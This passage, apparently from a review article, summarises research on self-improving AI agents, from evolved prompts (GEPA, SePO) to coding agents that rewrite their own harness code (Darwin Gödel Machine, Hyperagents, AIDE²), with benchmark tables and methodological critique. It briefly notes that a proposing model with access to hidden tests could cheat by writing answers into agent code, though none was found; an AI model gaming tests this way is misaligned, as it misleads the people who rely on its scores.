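| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
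| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average score is about six points higher, and it uses far fewer trials. It used most of these trials to score candidate prompts on the validation set, and had learned from only 79 to 737 trials by the time it reached its best prompt.

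Nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to look things up in several steps and a prompt can supply a search strategy the model wasn't using. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where the model probably needs more skill rather than better instructions. The comparison stops at 24,000 trials, and Agrawal and colleagues note that reinforcement learning projects often use hundreds of thousands. The results are good evidence that GEPA learns faster, but they don't show which method would do better with more trials.

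GEPA's optional crossover step, merge, builds a candidate from the best-evolved prompts of two separate lines of descent. With the same settings, merge raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 1.1 points on average and lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.5 points. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to the timing and number of merges, but *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) notes that they varied neither.

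### SePO: a prompt that rewrites itself

In GEPA, a person writes the instruction for rewriting prompts. Promptbreeder evolves these instructions, called mutation-prompts, but a person still writes the instruction for improving them. *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) removes this fixed top level with a prompt agent, a model that improves other agents' prompts as well as its own.

The work has two stages, called pre-training and fine-tuning, although neither changes any weights. In the pre-training stage, the prompt agent reads its own prompt along with examples of its successes and failures, and writes a new version. The new version's score depends on whether the task-prompts it produces make a task agent more accurate. This scoring directly rewards better ways of writing prompts, which Promptbreeder's does not. In the fine-tuning stage, the prompt agent keeps its best evolved prompt and uses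 it to improve a task agent's prompt for one task.

Both stages pick parents from an archive. The chance of picking candidate a is proportional to

exp((s_a − s_max)/τ) · 1/(1 + c_a)^0.4

Here s_a is the candidate's score, s_max is the highest score in the archive, c_a is the number of children the candidate already has, and τ grows with the spread of the scores. The search picks high-scoring candidates more often, but it also favors candidates it has rarely tried. If two candidates have equal scores, it picks one with three children 57% as often as one with none.

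Tao and colleagues describe the archived prompts as stepping stones. The search can branch from an older prompt, but unlike MAP-Elites, it never keeps a child that scores below its parent. The searches are also short, with each stage testing ten new prompts over five generations of two children.

SePO raised average accuracy over five tasks from 71.9% with hand-written prompts to 76.4%, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the task agent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the prompt agent. Its largest gains were on AIME 2025 (57.6% to 64.2%) and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 (37.3% to 43.4%). TextGrad, which revises prompts using written criticism passed back through the system, reached an average of 70.4%, below the hand-written prompts it started from. Tao and colleagues averaged all results over five runs, but didn't compare SePO with GEPA or Promptbreeder.

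When the prompt agent kept its hand-written prompt and skipped the first stage, the average was still 74.9%, so self-improvement accounts for about a third of the gain (1.4 of 4.5 points). Replacing the archive with a search that always builds on the newest candidate lowered the average more, to 72.6%. But that search is a weak baseline, because it continues from the newest prompt even when an earlier one was better. A comparison with ordinary hill climbing would show more clearly what the archive adds.

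The prompt agent's evolved prompt includes sensible warnings against telling a task agent to be brief, since a model needs to write out its steps to calculate accurately, and against telling it to guess what an examiner wants. SePO raised accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles from 97.0% to 99.9%, although the first stage never included Sudoku, and Tao and colleagues conclude that the prompt agent's skill extends to new kinds of task. But in their ablation without the first stage, the hand-written prompt agent did just as well, with a score of 99.95%, so the Sudoku result is weak support for that conclusion.

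### Do evolved prompts carry over?

SePO reuses a prompt for writing prompts, but each new task still needs its own search. It would take less compute to reuse the finished task prompt, for example by evolving it on a small model and then giving it to a larger one. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had evolved with Qwen3 8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points when the prompts were evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, where the evolved prompt contains instructions for finding the missing document that are useful to any model. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) also evolved prompts on Qwen3 8B and found that most of them still helped clearly on models from two other families.

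Other tests found much smaller gains. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six prompt optimisers, including GEPA, on chess puzzles with eight models. Only four of the models improved significantly with any optimiser. GEPA raised the average score for six of the eight, but never by much more than two points. They then tried the best prompt found for each of seven models on the other models. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and didn't change in two.

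A prompt that greatly improved one model did not necessarily help another. The prompt evolved for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model that gained most from optimisation, made five of the seven others worse. The prompt evolved for Jev 1.13, a weak model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, improved all seven others by 0.2 to 3.1 points. With this prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 17.6%, above the 16.3% that the best optimiser averaged when run directly on that model.

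A prompt tuned on one model can sharply lower another model's performance. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tuned prompts for correcting grammar. A prompt tuned on Gemini slightly improved Claude's score, from 57.6 to 58.4, but cut Qwen3 8B's from 50.7 to 23.6, because the smaller model then missed most of the errors it should have corrected. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that had evolved them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with hand-written prompts on both benchmarks. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts on Qwen3.5-9B for sorting the messages of a group chat into separate conversations, then tested them on Gemma-4-12B. One set kept its advantage in nearly every setting, but another, which had consistently helped Qwen, mostly did worse on Gemma than the starting prompt.

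A plausible explanation is that an evolved prompt mixes facts about the task with corrections for one model's tendencies, and only the facts carry over to other models. The score doesn't distinguish the two, because both raise it during the search. Anyone who uses an evolved prompt with a different model should therefore test it again and compare it with a simple prompt.

Prompts have transferred even less well to new tasks. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play short games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and measured how much worse each move was than the best one. The average loss was slightly smaller with the prompts trained on puzzles, but the difference wasn't significant for any of the three models.

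*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested whether GEPA's gains build up over time, using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. As GEPA worked on one group of tasks and then another, the agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Most of the new text was lessons filed under the names of particular tasks, and some of it appeared to be details copied from the training tasks. The prompt from the first group made the agent worse at the later tasks.

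## How does a coding agent evolve its own code?

Giving an agent a new tool means changing the code of its harness, not just its prompt. Language models write code well, so a search can use one to rewrite harnesses, much as it does with prompts.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a search of this kind called Meta Agent Search. A meta agent writes new task agents, which answer the test questions. Hu and colleagues supplied under 100 lines of code for basics such as calling a model, so the meta agent only has to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer. This function can call the model any number of times, in any order and with any prompts.

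1. The archive starts with well-known designs written by people, such as asking the model to reason step by step or having several copies debate.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design in words and then writes the code. It reviews the design twice to check that it is really new.
3. The search runs the new agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
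4. The new agent enters the archive with its score, however low, and the meta agent sees it in the next round.

GPT-4 wrote the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues ran 30 rounds for each subject and tested the resulting agents on held-out questions. For comparison, they ran OPRO, which changes only the prompt.

| Held-out questions | Best design by people | OPRO | Meta Agent Search |
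|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Many subjects mixed | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The differences in the last two rows are within the margin of error, about three points either way. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer those questions, and a better harness can't supply missing knowledge.

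On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent had several simulated experts criticise each draft answer. The three ideas behind this design appeared separately, in rounds 5, 11 and 12, and none raised the score much at first. The search could combine them because the archive had kept them.

The meta agent has the same model and instructions in round 30 as in round 1, so discoveries made during the search don't make it better at building agents. Hu and colleagues point out that the meta agent is also an agent, so a search could in principle improve it too.

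### Proof or test?

A system that rewrites itself needs some way to tell whether a change helped. In the early 1980s, the program EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But it depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove bad rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*). In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed using mathematical proof instead.

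A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also stores axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and the utility it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making it now would bring more utility than leaving the code alone. Once the searcher finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

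If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the utility of not rewriting includes any better rewrite it might find later. A small improvement that would rule out a larger one therefore fails the test. This is why Schmidhuber can prove that every rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function, whereas hill climbing can get stuck at a local optimum.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove some true statements, so the machine would miss some useful rewrites even with unlimited computing power. The problem is much worse with a language model, because nobody has axioms that predict how the model will respond to a new tool. For example, a testing tool that helps an agent in one setting may hurt its performance in another.

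### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. They also dropped the separate meta agent, so the same coding agent solves the tasks and edits its own code. Editing an agent is itself a programming task, so they assume that an agent that improves at programming will also improve at editing itself.

They started from a deliberately simple agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only show or overwrite whole files. Each new agent then comes about as follows:

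1. **Parent choice.** The search picks an agent from the archive by a formula that favours high scores and few children.
2. **Reading the logs.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. The record includes the parent's log, its attempted solution, the hidden tests and their results.
3. **Proposal.** o1 lists possible improvements, picks one and describes it as a request to a software engineer. Its instructions ask for a change that would help on any project.
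4. **Edit.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is the child.
5. **Staged tests.** The child tries ten tasks, and if it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. In the main experiment, a child that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two tried another 140.
6. **Entry to the archive.** The child joins if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Otherwise the search discards it.

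The staged tests save money, since testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

To choose a parent, the search gives each agent a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent has solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With three agents in the archive, the calculation might look like this:

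| Agent | Score α | Children n | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 35% |

If selection depended only on score, C would have a 61% chance of being picked and A would have 6%. The second factor shifts the search towards agents it has rarely tried, and every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of being picked. Broken children don't count in n, so an agent that produces only broken copies keeps its full weight.

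Much of the system stays fixed, including the model's weights, the formula, the rules of the archive and the instructions to o1. *Hyperagents* (2026), a later extension of this system, identifies those instructions as a handcrafted part that limits self-improvement. o1 also sees the hidden tests, so it could cheat by proposing to write the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

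### What 80 iterations produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench tasks are real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one by changing the project's code so that hidden tests pass. In the Verified version, people have checked that every task is solvable. Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages, and most of the exercises need changes to only one file.

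After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The full-set figures are a better measure of the improvement because the search selected the agent for its score on those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

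These scores are now out of date. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) began with an agent that already solved 52.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks before any evolution, mainly because it ran on a newer model. The more lasting results are the kinds of change the search found and the comparisons between versions of the search.

The best SWE-bench agent had an edit tool that could show selected lines and replace a single passage. Its harness made several attempts at each task and used another model call to choose among them. Two of this agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, had scored below their parents, so hill climbing would have discarded them.

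Some of these improvements carried over to other models. With the evolved harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The harness evolved on Polyglot, with o3-mini doing the tasks, transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three tasks out of 225 for each. These gains could easily be luck, though Zhang and colleagues count them as generalisation too.

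Transfer between benchmarks was clearer. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved there.

They also tested which parts of the method matter by removing or changing them:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
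| No archive: always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy: always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without self-improvement, the search did well early on, then levelled off. Only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system, so the evolved agents seem to have edited code more reliably than the starting agent did.

The version without an archive has the same weakness as the newest-candidate search in the SePO experiments, because one bad edit harms every later agent. The greedy version is a fairer comparison for open-ended search because it resembles ordinary hill climbing. The full system beat it by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, which is evidence that it helps to build on weaker agents too.

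But the evidence comes from very few runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeats only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the greedy search varies as little, luck probably doesn't explain the gap. They also matched the number of iterations but not the spending. On SWE-bench, the versions without self-improvement or without an archive each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system, probably because more of their agents failed the first ten tasks and weren't tested further.

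### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that they will have good children. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. For instance, an agent could score well because of tangled code that is hard to build on.

Their system instead judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the tasks that the whole clade has solved, S, and failed, F. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the next step, in which the search draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

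Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F))

and edits the agent with the highest draw. A Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible success rate is, given the results so far, and κ controls how widely the draws spread. With few results, the draws vary a lot, so a little-tested clade sometimes wins and gets a chance to prove itself.

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, but its two children solved only 4 each. Agent B solved 9 of 20, and its two children solved 13 and 14. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, A would be nearly twice as likely as B to become a parent again. The Huxley-Gödel Machine compares A's clade, with 20 of 60 tasks solved, to B's, with 36 of 60. With κ = 1, the draws centre on about 0.34 for A and 0.60 for B, so B gets the higher draw almost every time.

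The Huxley-Gödel Machine also allocates its tests differently. At each step, it either creates a new agent or runs an existing one on another task, so it doesn't have to run a full set of tests on an agent that starts badly. It creates an agent only if N^α is at least the number of agents it already has, where N is the number of test results so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, for example, 200 results allow about 24 agents.

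*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem that links this clade measure to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Under certain assumptions, a search that knew the measure's true value for every agent could simulate a Gödel machine. A real search has only an estimate from a few descendants, and no estimate for a new agent. The theorem is a reason to aim for this measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find the best agent.

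### Learning from other agents

In both systems, an edit draws on the record of a single agent, so if one branch of the family tree invents a useful tool, agents in other branches can get it only by inventing it again. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), two parents share their records. Each contributes its past code changes and the log and result of a task it failed. Each then reads the combined material and edits its own code.

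The search picks the two agents with the highest value of

α · √novelty

where novelty is the average distance to the four most similar agents, as in novelty search. It measures distance by which tasks each agent solves, so two agents with very different code count as alike if they succeed on the same tasks. An agent that solves 50% of tasks with a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.15, ahead of one that solves 60% with a novelty of 0.04, which gets 0.12.

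Weng and colleagues compared the group method with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, using the same models and the same number of new agents. The group method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7% and 68.3%. The group method's best agent had eight of the nine tool improvements that mattered most on SWE-bench, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five. The other four appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, but in branches that never led to its best agent.

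The SWE-bench score rose from the starting agent's 20.0% to 71.0%, but some of that rise came from a change of model, because both searches began with Claude Haiku 4.5 and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. In another test, Weng and colleagues put bugs into an agent's harness. The group method repaired them in 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5 for the rival method, but it had access to a working relative of the broken agent.

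The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues built on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, compares records already in the archive. An edit can still start from a single failure, as before. It can also start from one agent's records on two tasks, to find a weakness behind both, or from two agents' records on the same task, to find what one did better. The agent works out what the other did and adapts the idea without copying its code. The search prioritizes testing agents on tasks that another agent has failed, so that such comparisons are possible more often.

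Liu and colleagues argue that comparisons narrow down the possible causes of a failure. Suppose a task needs four parts of the harness to work, and one of them is faulty. After a single failure, the fault could be in any of the four. If the agent also fails a task that uses only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, it must be in one of those two. Repairing one of the two at random is twice as likely to fix the fault as repairing one of the four.

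The proof of a general version of this result assumes that the comparison is sound, for example that the two failures share a cause. In the paper's simulations, the new method did no better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine when comparisons didn't make repairs more likely to succeed.

They also tested both systems on real tasks. Both started from the same agent and used the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 evaluations and 24 edits each. The last two rows of the table show how well the agents that evolved on Polyglot did on unseen tasks that were harder or more varied.

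| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The lead on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks. The lead on Polyglot is much larger, but an ablation gives reason for caution. Without comparisons between agents, the score fell to 74.6%, below that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes no comparisons. Either comparing only one agent's tasks with each other lowers the score, or chance can change a run's score by several points. Liu and colleagues say they could do only a few repeated runs.

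### Reading the whole population's records

Yan and colleagues published Population-Centered Evolution in October 2026, after noticing that the agents in a search can together solve many more tasks than the best agent solves alone. In one run of the group method, the population solved nine more of the 60 search tasks than its best agent did.

Their search chooses parents in the same way as the group method but gives them more to learn from. It keeps the records of every agent it has tested, including those that can't become parents. After picking a parent and a task to study, it works as follows:

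1. A program counts how every agent with a record on that task fared.
2. A model reads a selection of the logs, solutions and past code changes. It writes an observation of at most 60 words about what separates success from failure, and names up to three files worth checking.
3. In a separate step, the same model checks whether the observation applies to the parent's own code and proposes an edit.
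4. The parent's copy receives the edit and takes the usual tests.

Of the 17 agents with records on one SWE-bench task, six had solved it, ten had submitted no change, and one had changed only the tests. Earlier edits had let agents retry more often, but this hadn't reliably prevented empty submissions. The parent's code let a task end without checking for a change. The new edit added this check and a limited number of repair attempts. A single agent's log would have shown one empty submission, but not that the problem was common or that more retries hadn't solved it.

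Yan and colleagues compared their method with the group method, giving both the same DeepSeek models, the same starting agent and ten generations of two children each.

| Test | Starting agent | Group method | Population-Centered Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, all 200 tasks | 52.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| SWE-bench, the 140 held-out tasks | 50.0% | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| Polyglot, all 225 tasks | 65.1% | 90.8% | 96.7% |
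| Polyglot, the 165 held-out tasks | 62.4% | 90.3% | 97.0% |

These figures describe one evolved agent per method and benchmark, from the main run. Yan and colleagues ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. On Polyglot, the best agents in the new method's runs solved 60, 59 and 60 of the 60 search tasks, against 54, 51 and 49 for the group method, so its advantage there is convincing. On SWE-bench, the new method's best agents solved 45 search tasks in each run, against 43 and 41 for the group method. The new method's agent solved only four more of the 140 held-out SWE-bench tasks than the group method's agent. But on a further 60 tasks from 12 projects, which each agent tried five times, the new method averaged 70.3% and the group method 65.3%.

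The gap between the share of tasks solved by the whole population and the share solved by its best agent was also smaller with the new method. It averaged 10.0 points on SWE-bench, compared with 14.2 for the group method, and was 0.6 points on Polyglot, compared with 14.4. The two populations solved about the same number of tasks overall, so the new method mainly produced a single agent that could solve more of them.

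Part of the gap is luck, though, because a task counts as solved by the population if any agent solves it once. The group method's best Polyglot agent solved 92.0% of the search tasks on average over five attempts but solved every task at least once, so a single agent produced a gap of eight points. Luck also inflates the scores that the search uses to pick its winner. The new method's winner on Polyglot had a perfect search score but averaged 96.0% when retested.

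Further runs on Polyglot varied the information given to the proposing model. The best agent solved 56 of the 60 search tasks when the model received a separate summary of each agent's record, and 59 when it received only the counts from step 1. A short list of outcome counts may therefore be more useful than a long file of individual histories, but each variant ran only once.

Despite its extra analysis, the method used 36% fewer tokens than the group method on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, because its agents finished their tasks in fewer steps. The evolved Polyglot harness also raised seven other models' scores on the search tasks by 25.7 points on average. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the score rose from 66.7% to 100%. The harness transferred much better than most evolved prompts did, probably because a missing check or a clumsy tool lowers any model's performance.

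These runs relied little on a variety of parents. In two of the three Polyglot runs, a single early agent was a parent of almost every later child. The largest improvements, 17 to 19 tasks from one edit, started from agents that scored below their population's median. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such agents because one of them may eventually lead to a better agent. In these runs, the records left by all the agents seem to have mattered more than which agents became parents.

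## Do these systems get better at improving themselves?

Three claims about an agent that rewrites itself need to be kept separate: that it scores higher, that it is getting better at rewriting itself, and that the improvement is speeding up. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sets out the evidence that each claim needs. It uses the term "improver" for the part of a system that proposes changes.

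| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent gets better at tasks | The final agent beats the starting agent on held-out tasks, with the same budget for doing them |
| It gets better at producing better agents | An earlier and a later improver work on the same starting agent with the same budget, and the later one produces agents that do better on held-out tasks |
| Each round makes the next one faster | The same comparison, repeated over many rounds, shows the improver's advantage growing once all costs are counted |

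The comparison in the second row is called a swap test. Suppose the improvers from rounds 0, 1, 2 and 3 each work on the same agent with the same budget, and add 5, 7, 7.5 and 7.5 points. The system has produced a better improver, but improvement isn't accelerating, because the second update to the improver added only 0.5 points and the third added nothing. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds the condition that the system must go on to use the revised improver.

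A rising score can't establish the second claim, because in an ordinary run the improver and the agent it works on change together. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both score zero. One lacks the knowledge a task requires, so any improver can add only 0.1 to its score. The other gives the right answers in the wrong format, so any improver can add 0.8. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver works on the second, the later one looks far better even if they are equally good. An improver that is getting better can also appear to be getting worse, because gains shrink as the agent nears a perfect score.

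The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when evolved agents made the edits than when the starting agent made them all, so letting the editing agent change helped over the whole run. But the two runs soon had different agents to edit, so the comparison doesn't show that a later agent would improve the same agent more than an earlier one would.

Swap tests, which run an earlier and a later improver from an identical start with equal budgets, are rare. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test. One of the four tested MetaRSI, a system built to change a model's training data, harness and weights, along with its own rules for proposing those changes (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *MetaRSI / RSI2*). The original improver added 4.9 points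 to one copy of a system, and the updated improver added 7.2 to another copy. Another of the four tested STOP, a program that rewrites the code it uses to improve other code. Its improved version helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so a better improver may require a capable enough model.

### Hyperagents: an improver that can edit itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that better agents are also better at editing themselves. This is plausible only for coding tasks. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't help an agent edit its own program.

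*Hyperagents* puts the task agent and the meta agent in a single Python program called a hyperagent. The meta agent can edit any part of this program, including the code and instructions that determine how it makes edits. It receives the program, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. The first task agent makes one model call and returns the output. The search keeps an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents lie outside the editable program.

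In the main experiment, hyperagents worked on two tasks in the same run. They predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and they wrote a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot while it learns. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the held-out task it had to raise its body as high as possible, which calls for jumping. The table gives median held-out scores over five runs of 100 rounds.

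| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent can't change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than every other search except the hand-adapted one. The zeros for paper review exaggerate the gain, though, because the starting agent didn't give its decisions in the required format and so scored zero however good its judgment was. Notes that one hyperagent kept during the search imply that about half the papers had been accepted, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. The improvement in judging papers is therefore probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

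To measure the meta agent separately, the researchers defined improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts with a task agent A and produces up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. M itself stays the same throughout. The search picks the new agent with the best validation score, and then:

imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of A

Suppose A scores 0.20 on the test and M produces three agents. Their validation scores are 0.35, 0.50 and 0.45, and their test scores are 0.38, 0.44 and 0.47. The second agent has the best validation score, so we use its test score, and imp@3 = 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24. The third agent scored higher on the test, but picking it for that reason would mean using the test for selection.

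The researchers then took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward tasks and tested them on an unfamiliar one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The score measures how often the grades agree with those of human experts. In separate runs, the researchers transferred either the whole hyperagent or only one of its parts, using the original version of any part they didn't transfer.

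| Transferred part | imp@50, median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task agent and meta agent | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |

The second and last rows both start from the same task agent and run for 50 rounds, so comparing them shows the effect of swapping the meta agent. Chen and colleagues objected in October 2026 that the experiment moved the task agent together with the meta agent. The November revision of *Hyperagents* addresses this by reporting the effect of each separately, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

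Some of that benefit seems to come from useful working habits. The evolved hyperagents recorded scores over time and kept notes on what they had tried, which could help with almost any task. One wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later change had overcorrected, making the agent accept 94% of papers.

However, the original task agent again scored zero because its output was in the wrong format, so imp@50 partly measures whether a meta agent can find and repair that fault. The researchers also tried a transferred meta agent on ProofAutoGrader, a working grader designed by people. After 200 rounds, its score had risen only from 0.670 to 0.700. This grader left less room for improvement, and there was no matching run with the original meta agent to show how much the transfer helped. *Verification and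 Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also points out that some candidates take longer to run than others, so equal numbers of rounds may not mean equal computing time.

A final experiment tested whether gains build up from one run to the next. The researchers let the transferred hyperagents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, and the best agents reached a median score of 0.640. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents improved faster at first, so transfer seems to give them a head start, but new hyperagents can mostly catch up. The researchers write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

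### AIDE²: improving a research agent

An agent that does AI research is a natural candidate for self-improvement, because AI research includes designing better agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², which improves such an agent using two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve the code for a task, such as training a model to make more accurate predictions. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits one solution after spending a fixed amount of money, so it can't improve its grade just by spending more. In the outer loop, a second research agent reads the earlier versions of the first agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version's code. The new version replaces the best one only if it earns a higher private grade, which is the average score of its submitted solutions on data it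 never sees.

The outer loop is a form of hill climbing. In an eight-day run it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A product that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

One change made the inner agent's search less like hill climbing. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent keeps solutions from five strategies, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites, and favors the strategies with better past results while still trying the others. Every five steps, it also continues the best solution under a different strategy. Another change replaced the full history in each prompt with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. A budget set in dollars can then cover more attempts.

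Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that the search had never used. Higher values are better in every row of the table.

| Held-out benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent by step 47 | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
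| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent clearly outperforms the starting agent on all four benchmarks. It clearly outperforms the human-engineered agent only on ALE-Bench and weather forecasting, and the forecasting result comes from one task with three runs. On the other two benchmarks, the differences between the final agent and the human-engineered agent are small enough to be luck. From step 47 to the final agent, only the ALE-Bench score rose appreciably.

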